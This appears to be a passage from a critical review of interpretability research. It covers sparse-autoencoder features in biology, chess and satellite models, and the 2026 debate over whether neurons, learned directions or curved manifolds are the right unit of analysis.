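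The classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned some peculiarity of the Oxford samples would also do poorly on other data. The company acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, and says that tests on larger groups are under way. The evidence so far is encouraging, but the hypothesis has not been confirmed.

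The final classifier uses only the raw data, and cancer researchers had been using fragment lengths to detect tumours since at least 2019. A researcher who knew that work could have tried the same idea on Alzheimer's without Pleiades, though Goodfire writes that nobody had done so systematically. Goodfire describes the network's role as "hypothesis triage", meaning that it helped the team decide what to test first. The team could measure that help by screening all the raw measurements in the 81 people and checking whether fragment length ranks first without guidance from the network.

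### Genes that work together and genes that control others

The Alzheimer's study used activations to answer one question, whereas Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, catalogued all the features he could extract with dictionaries from two networks, Geneformer and scGPT. Each network had been trained on records of which genes were active in about 30 million individual cells. A row of the activation matrix represents one gene in one cell. Kendiukhov trained a TopK dictionary for every layer, which gave 82,525 live features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

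Kendiukhov described each feature by the 20 genes that activate it most and compared these genes with the entries in five databases of known biology. He used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely each overlap was to arise by chance. For example, if 200 of 20,000 genes belong to a pathway (a set of genes that work together on one task), 20 random genes would include 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of including five or more would be less than one in 500,000. He corrected for the number of tests by controlling the false discovery rate. Between 29 and 59 per cent of features matched at least one database entry, depending on the layer and the network. Some corresponded to well-known processes such as cell division and DNA repair.

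These matches are all rediscoveries, because a feature can match only what is already in a database. They also have an obvious source in the raw data, since genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells. Biologists routinely find such groups by correlating gene activity directly. Kendiukhov doesn't report the same analysis for an untrained network, which would help show how much the training contributed.

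He does compare the features with the 50 strongest components of a method closely related to principal component analysis. Only 0.2 per cent of Geneformer's features had a cosine above 0.7 with any component, and he concludes that standard methods miss nearly everything. But the features are almost perpendicular to one another, and at most two perpendicular features can have a cosine above 0.7 with the same component. Fifty components could therefore match only about 100 of a layer's 4,600 features, or 2 per cent, whatever the network had learned.

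Kendiukhov's most informative test examined whether Geneformer had learned how genes regulate one another. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other or because something else controls both, and records of ordinary cells can't easily distinguish these cases. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes each factor controls, suppressing a factor should change the features connected with those genes in particular.

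He used published data from an experiment in which researchers had suppressed genes one at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. He took 20 cells for each of 100 suppressed genes, including 48 transcription factors, ran them through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation differed clearly from that in untreated cells. Suppression changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. For each transcription factor, he then tested whether the top genes of the changed features included more of its known targets than chance would explain. They did for only three of the 48, or 6 per cent, and he had set 30 per cent as the target for success.

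One explanation was that the dictionary had been trained only on leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time five factors passed at the same layer, but none of the original three was among them. Because changing the dictionary completely changed which factors passed, the few successes were probably due to chance as well.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which ones control others. The result fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. Suppressing a gene typically changed only two or three features, which leaves few genes to compare with the list of known targets. He also notes that the list covers only a fraction of the real targets. The raw data would provide a useful control. If suppressing a gene barely changed the activity of its known targets in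 the cells themselves, no analysis of Geneformer's activations could have found them.

New biology might be found among the features without a match, which are roughly half of Geneformer's. Kendiukhov found that at least 95 per cent of the unmatched features in the layers he checked tend to be active alongside features that do have a match. But he divided each layer's features into only 6 to 12 groups that cover nearly all of them, so almost any unmatched feature would share a group with matched ones. He suggests that most of these features aren't random noise, but leaves open whether they mean anything to a biologist.

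### Known biology in protein and DNA models

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, much as ordinary language models learn from text. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of one such model, ESM-2. In a single layer, it found up to 2,548 features that correlated strongly with known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. These too are rediscoveries, so the count is better evidence of how easily people can interpret the features than of anything about biology. A feature can still suggest something new about a particular protein if it activates at a place where the protein database records nothing.

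In August 2025, Onkar Gujral, Mihir Bafna, Eric Alm and Bonnie Berger published a similar study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to MIT News, Berger said that such features have "the potential to reveal novel biological insights". The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* explains that the team used the language model Claude to help label the features, with information such as a protein's name, family and related pathways. They also used transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that follows how information changes from one layer to the next. The labels describe known biology, and biologists can already recognise many protein families by comparing sequences directly. The features have yet to produce the new insights Berger described.

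*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements instead of database entries. The measurements come from experiments in which biologists changed a protein's amino acids one at a time and tested how well each version still worked. The protein tended to lose more of its function when a change weakened a feature linked to a known function at more positions. No data from these experiments was used to train the features, so the measurements were a fair test. But biologists already knew that damage to functional parts stops a protein from working. ESM-2 can also predict the effects of such changes without a dictionary, and the features mainly help to explain its predictions.

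A feature may work less well on examples other than those used to name it. The developers of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, reported a feature that responds to prophages, which are virus genomes embedded in the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some, it was active only at prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature's score is respectable given that it was not trained to detect prophages, but anyone with a list of known prophages would do better to train the classifier.

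### Turning labels into predictions

A label such as "zinc-binding sites" implies something that a program can check. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used such checks to test labels. They examined 141 features from a middle layer of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

They first checked whether each feature responded to anything recognisable. They gave a language model four short stretches of protein that activated the feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For 17 features, it was right at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing. Separately, the language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. The researchers turned each of these 17 features' descriptions into two predictions, one about the amino acid that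 the feature responds to and one about that amino acid's context, such as being next to a zinc atom.

All 17 predictions about amino acids were correct, as expected, because the language model had seen which ones were highlighted. To test the predictions about context, Jedryszek and Crook compared the amino acids that activated each feature only with other occurrences of the same amino acids. Zinc usually binds to histidine and cysteine, so any feature that responds to these two will seem to detect zinc sites. If 2 per cent of all histidines and cysteines are at zinc sites but 20 per cent of those that activate the feature are, the ratio is ten times what the amino acids alone would explain. Four zinc features passed this test, with ratios between 6 and 13. One of them had narrowly failed the odd-one-out test. Overall, 11 of the 16 context predictions that they could check were correct. The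 other five came from plausible descriptions but failed, although some of those tests may have had too few examples.

The test isn't entirely independent, because the language model's input also included nearby entries from the database that the researchers used to check its descriptions. Leaving out the proteins in that input changed none of the results. Stricter exclusions left two features untestable and put a third below the threshold.

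One feature responds to histidine in the sequence histidine, arginine, aspartate (HRD), which is typical of a large group of enzymes called kinases. It found 9 of the 23 HRD sequences in the data. A text search would find all 23, but at the usual frequencies of these amino acids, about 13 would occur by chance, so the feature may have picked out most of the real kinase sites. The motif and the zinc sites are already well known, and every confirmed label is a rediscovery. Jedryszek and Crook contribute a procedure that could also reject a false claim about something unknown, as long as suitable data exist.

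They also found that a simple rule, based only on which amino acids were highlighted, picked the odd one out as well as the language model did. The rule was right in 36 per cent of trials, compared with 34 per cent for the language model, and 16 of the 17 features would also have passed with it. Most of the apparent interpretability was a preference for one amino acid.

Their results also complicate the use of repeated training to test whether features are real. All four zinc features and the HRD feature had poor matches in dictionaries trained from other random seeds. A researcher who kept only features that recurred across seeds would have discarded all five and been left mostly with features that respond to a particular amino acid almost everywhere it appears.

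*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies two networks that summarise a year of satellite images as a list of numbers for every ten-metre square of land. For one of them, AlphaEarth, 88 per cent of the dictionary features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, whereas a typical column of the original data matched 12. The features therefore seem much more specific, but most of them matched no group at all. A control dictionary with frozen random directions showed the same pattern, so the researchers attribute it to sparsity rather than to anything the dictionary had learned about the land. The trained dictionaries did rebuild the data better, leaving an eighth as much of the variation unexplained. The researchers also looked for subtypes of woodland that ordinary maps don't distinguish. They consider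 the results a hint of what might be possible, but not yet reliable enough to use.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's chess

Researchers can check a feature from a biology model against measurements, and people can try to learn one from a chess model. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for ideas that human players might not have.

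Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with one that it considered and rejected. It looks for a direction, using as few neurons as possible, along which the activations are higher throughout the preferred line. Such a direction is a candidate concept, and it has no name. The researchers then applied two filters:

- *Can another player learn it?* They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't play the concept's moves, trained it on example positions and tested it on new ones. They kept a concept only if the weaker version improved.
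- *Is it new?* They tried to rebuild the direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in games between top human players. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, without being told the answers. Next they studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

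| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but they were tested on few puzzles. The first three had 12 puzzles per stage. The fourth had 16 and solved just one more than before. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

The scores compare each player only with their own earlier results, so the improvement could have other causes. The final puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned something more general than the particular concepts, such as that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet move to an obvious one. To separate these explanations, the researchers could show some players AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts before the final puzzles. The scores also measure only agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show whether the grandmasters went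 on to win more games.

In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) describe the human study as a preliminary proof of concept. The claim that these ideas are new to chess is still a hypothesis. The novelty filter compares activation patterns in two collections of games, so a concept could pass even if players had known it for years but rarely had the chance to use it.

For AlphaZero, the counterpart of raw data is the record of its games. Strong players already learn from chess programs by studying their moves, and the grandmasters in this experiment also saw only positions and moves, never the activations. The researchers used the directions to choose the puzzles and group them by concept. To test whether that helped, researchers could teach one group of players with these puzzles and another with positions chosen only because AlphaZero's move was unexpected.

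## 2026: neurons, directions or curved surfaces as the unit of analysis

The chess researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions, most of the biology studies used dictionary entries, and ExplaiNN's rules referred to single neurons. Each choice gives the activation matrix different columns, and a search can find only patterns that can be expressed in those columns. In 2026 researchers argued about which columns to use, and some proposed using curved surfaces instead.

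### Seven days on a circle

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and lies in two columns of the table. There are at least three ways to describe the same seven points:

| Day | Column 1 | Column 2 | Active entry in a dictionary of seven | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0° |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 2 | 51° |
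| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 3 | 103° |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 4 | 154° |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 5 | 206° |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 6 | 257° |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 7 | 309° |

Column 1 is positive from Sunday to Tuesday, so an analyst might call it "start of the week". If the circle were turned by 90 degrees, column 1 would be positive on a different set of days, and the label would no longer fit.

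A sparse autoencoder could rebuild the circle of weekdays from three directions 120 degrees apart. Tuesday would then need a total strength of 1.98, compared with 1 if it had its own entry, so a sparsity penalty favours seven separate entries, one for each day. Each entry can be described perfectly, but the strengths no longer show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

Adding 51.4 degrees to the angle gives the next day, even from Sunday to Monday. But the angle isn't a weighted sum of the columns, so a search for neurons or directions can't find it.

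### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped find some of the best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread that evidence.

Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

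Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neurons for unrelated things. He found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

If a change of architecture can make the same number of neurons readable, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original network was so hard to read. Researchers may therefore have drawn the wrong general lesson from the original network's neurons. His result doesn't show that they were wrong to find those neurons confusing, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

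Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example.

He also reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood.

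Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern *recursive generalisation* and treats the later responses as extensions of the first. Someone who saw the neuron only in its final state might reasonably call it polysemantic. An imaginative rater could also use the category to connect many unrelated responses, so the audit needs blind ratings and a comparison with random directions.

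### Testing the neurons of a language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from November, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. The neurons are in the MLP, the sublayer that processes each position separately. Each one calculates

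a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list of numbers reaching the neuron, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers. Because u · x can be negative, so can the activation.

The researchers first tested whether the model needs only a few neurons at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. This average can hide damage to a rare ability, such as recognising ski resorts in the VGG-16 experiment.

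They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions in three ways:

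- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- It simulated strong activations token by token. Using these in place of a removed neuron's real activations recovered 73 per cent of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable.
- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

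The first test is easy to pass, since a description that is far too broad can still separate strong examples from random text. The second is more convincing because it measures an effect on the model, though it covers only strong activations.

Neither test shows that neurons are better units than other columns, because dictionaries with random parts can also produce describable features. Tigges and colleagues appropriately include random-direction baselines when they analyze the neurons' roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already compared neurons with dictionary features for tracing the causes of an output, and found MLP neurons to be just as sparse a basis. If so, training a dictionary doesn't necessarily make an explanation shorter.

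### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have the same effect on the model's output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also in text about John the evangelist. In both cases it makes "John" a more likely output. A description based only on the neuron's inputs had not mentioned the name.

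In at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

The qualification "at once" matters because a neuron adds w when its activation is positive and the opposite of w when it is negative, so it could contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others. Cammarata's practice of counting poles separately also allows for this, since two unrelated poles would count as two clean units.

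### More neurons in larger models

The first replies to Goodfire accepted many of its measurements but questioned how far they generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's figure of 2.9 per cent and measures how many neurons each model must keep per token.

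The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number needed also rose with model size in the three other families of ordinary, or "dense", models.

These results suggest that even with a perfect label for every neuron, explaining a single token could require reading hundreds of thousands of labels. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a neuron can have one clear meaning no matter how many others are active. For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is an average of about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. By comparison, the dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active entries per token, although they lost more information.

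inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire left one group of neurons, the always-on shared expert, untouched. Counting that group, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent. When the post ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. According to the post, this may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token the router receives.

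The choice of text could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. A description is most useful if it predicts the model's behaviour in such cases better than someone could by reading the prompt.

### The case for directions

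A single neuron can mix units that an analyst would want to separate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a fixed number of neurons fire at a time and, according to the paper's tests, each neuron has a single meaning. When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones, so a person reading the dense neurons would have trouble recovering the original units. But the researchers knew those units existed because they had built them into the model, and an ordinary dense network may have no such units.

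In AlexNet, principal components seem to be a better unit of analysis than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds them easier to understand and more faithful to the network's function. This is compatible with Bau's earlier finding that AlexNet's neurons match far more concepts than random directions do, since neurons can be better than random directions and still worse than principal components.

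The two kinds of column, neurons and learned directions, may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "Neurons in Disguise" in its subtitle. For those features, choosing one kind over the other would make little difference.

In practice, the best unit of analysis depends on the task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Using neurons requires no labels or extra training, which helps when the analyst doesn't yet know what to look for.

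Some methods still use neurons but change the size of the unit. *DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron into subunits that add up to the original. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons that recur across prompts. In one example, the researchers removed every MLP neuron in six layers except six such neurons and four that are always on, and the model kept most of its prediction. Many prompts could not be explained this way.

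### When a dictionary breaks up a surface

Neurons and directions are straight because each has a fixed direction and only its strength varies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that seem to lie on curves and surfaces instead. They call these shapes *manifolds* but admit that the word is "partly hope". Three of them also worked on Goodfire's neuron paper, so the two positions don't come from rival groups.

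The researchers wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a day, year, temperature or colour, and recorded the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the principal components, the days formed a ring and the colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly.

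This intervention shows that the region affects the output, which the shape alone would not show. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve. In the seven-day example, a straight line between neighbouring days is never more than about a tenth of the radius away from the circle, so a model that ignored the circle could give similar results.

The researchers distinguish several ways in which a dictionary can represent a surface. In *capture*, a small fixed group of entries can reconstruct every point on the surface. In *shattering*, different entries represent different parts of it, as when each day has its own entry. In *dilution*, many overlapping entries represent the surface together, and no small group is sufficient.

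To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 entries on sparse mixtures of these shapes. The dictionaries captured the surfaces best with about four entries active at a time. Fewer active entries shattered the surfaces, and many more diluted them.

None of the five autoencoder designs achieved compact capture on Llama. The researchers analysed only dictionaries that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, so poor reconstruction wasn't the cause. When the inputs were years, some features responded to the last digit, and so to every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Each feature had a sensible description, but an analyst would have to combine several to see that the model represented the years in order.

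This could explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, since they could divide the same circle in different places. It would also explain why amplifying one feature can work badly, since doing so pushes the activation off the surface instead of along it.

The researchers tried to group the features that belong to the same surface by looking at which features are active together or exclude each other. They fitted an *Ising model*, a model from physics, which estimates the direct link between each pair of features after accounting for how often each is active and for indirect links through other features. For three known surfaces, this grouped the features much better than comparing their directions did.

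The same procedure found a group of features that seems to encode the degree of measurement error or imprecision in scientific text. Nobody had specified this concept in advance, so it is the kind of hypothesis that dictionaries are supposed to provide. Bhalla and colleagues still call the regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

### A theory of atomic features

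Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend directions as the unit of analysis. They assume that each activation row is a sum of a few *atoms*, features with fixed directions, and derive what should happen as dictionaries grow. For data in which every input needs at most K atoms and the atoms appear in a rich enough variety of combinations, they prove that a dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms can rebuild every row exactly only if it uses at least 2K entries for some inputs.

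The paper's example is a person who often sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for the two together saves space, but describing a tree alone would then take that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient once the person has to describe enough different scenes.

Real dictionaries are too small to contain every atom. The theory predicts that they recover the most common atoms first and keep them as the dictionaries grow. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the size of the dictionary only doubles the guaranteed number of recovered atoms. Recovery in simulations was much better than this guarantee.

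They tested three predictions on two embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries:

- *Common features should persist.* About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
- *Dictionaries trained on different text should share features.* Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.
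- *Broad features should return after splitting.* In one model, a feature for words beginning with "a" seemed to disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones.

For the last prediction, a feature in the smallest dictionary detected 96 per cent of the words beginning with "ab". Its closest match detected only 24 per cent in a dictionary of 2,048 entries, but 95 per cent in the largest dictionary. The largest dictionary could also use four times as many entries per text, and the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use the same number. A tight limit on active entries may therefore cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does.

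Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between random seeds, which seems to conflict with the persistence results, but they used a stricter matching rule and studied activations inside language models instead of finished embeddings. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream.

They also explain how straight directions could produce the evidence for curved surfaces. If each day of the week often slightly activates the features for neighbouring days, the seven days can form a ring even when the features' directions have nothing in common. In their experiments, small sets of features recovered curved arrangements of dates and colours. A curved arrangement therefore doesn't refute a dictionary of straight directions, but it remains unclear which description the network's later layers use.

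### Asking another model to describe the activations

An analyst can also avoid choosing columns by training a language model to describe activations in ordinary text. In LatentQA and its successors, known as activation oracles, researchers insert recorded activations into a language model and train it to answer questions about them, such as "what is this person trying to do?" An answer can combine information from any number of neurons or directions and describe a relationship that no single column contains. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a related approach to explain the features of sparse autoencoders.

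The model that describes the activations may add information they don't contain. Given activations from "He watched Rick and Morty", it might generate the description "a sentence about an American cartoon". That would be true, but the activations may contain only the names, and the describing model may have added the rest from its training. A correct description is therefore not enough to show that the information was in the activations.

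One way to test whether the information in a description comes from the network under study or from the describer is to train the network on an invented fact, such as the employer of a fictional person, and withhold that fact from the describer. If the describer can name the employer from activations recorded before the network has written it, the information must have come from the network. Scrambled activations would serve as a control, since a describer that gives equally detailed answers to them is guessing.

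### Observations that would favour one unit

Descriptions based on neurons and on curved surfaces can both be accurate for the same network. For example, seven neurons could each respond to one day of the week and add that day's point to the residual stream, with the seven points lying on a circle. The dispute would then be about whether later layers treat the days as seven separate items or as positions on the circle.

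A longer step around the circle, from Monday to Thursday, would help to test whether the model treats the angle as a variable. Halfway along the straight line between the two days, the activation is close to the centre and doesn't clearly represent any day. Halfway along the arc, it lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model does use the angle, moving the activation along the arc should make it answer "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday". The researcher could also fit the circle without any examples of Tuesday and check whether the point at 51 degrees still produces that answer. If it did, the result would be hard to explain by treating the days as a list of unrelated features.

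The most useful evidence for neurons as the unit of analysis would be a blind comparison. Raters would see examples from neurons, dictionary entries and random directions in the same MLP layer without knowing which were which. The examples would include weak activations and the difficult texts that testingthewaters proposes. The result would support neurons only if their descriptions were clearer than those of random directions and predicted the effect of removing the neuron. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90 per cent figure, which could supply part of this evidence.

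The case for learned directions would be stronger if dictionaries trained on the residual stream with different random seeds and different text contained the same features, and if it took fewer of these features than neurons to reproduce the model's output at the same loss. The count should include whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Otherwise, a dictionary could look simpler by leaving out the difficult part of the computation.
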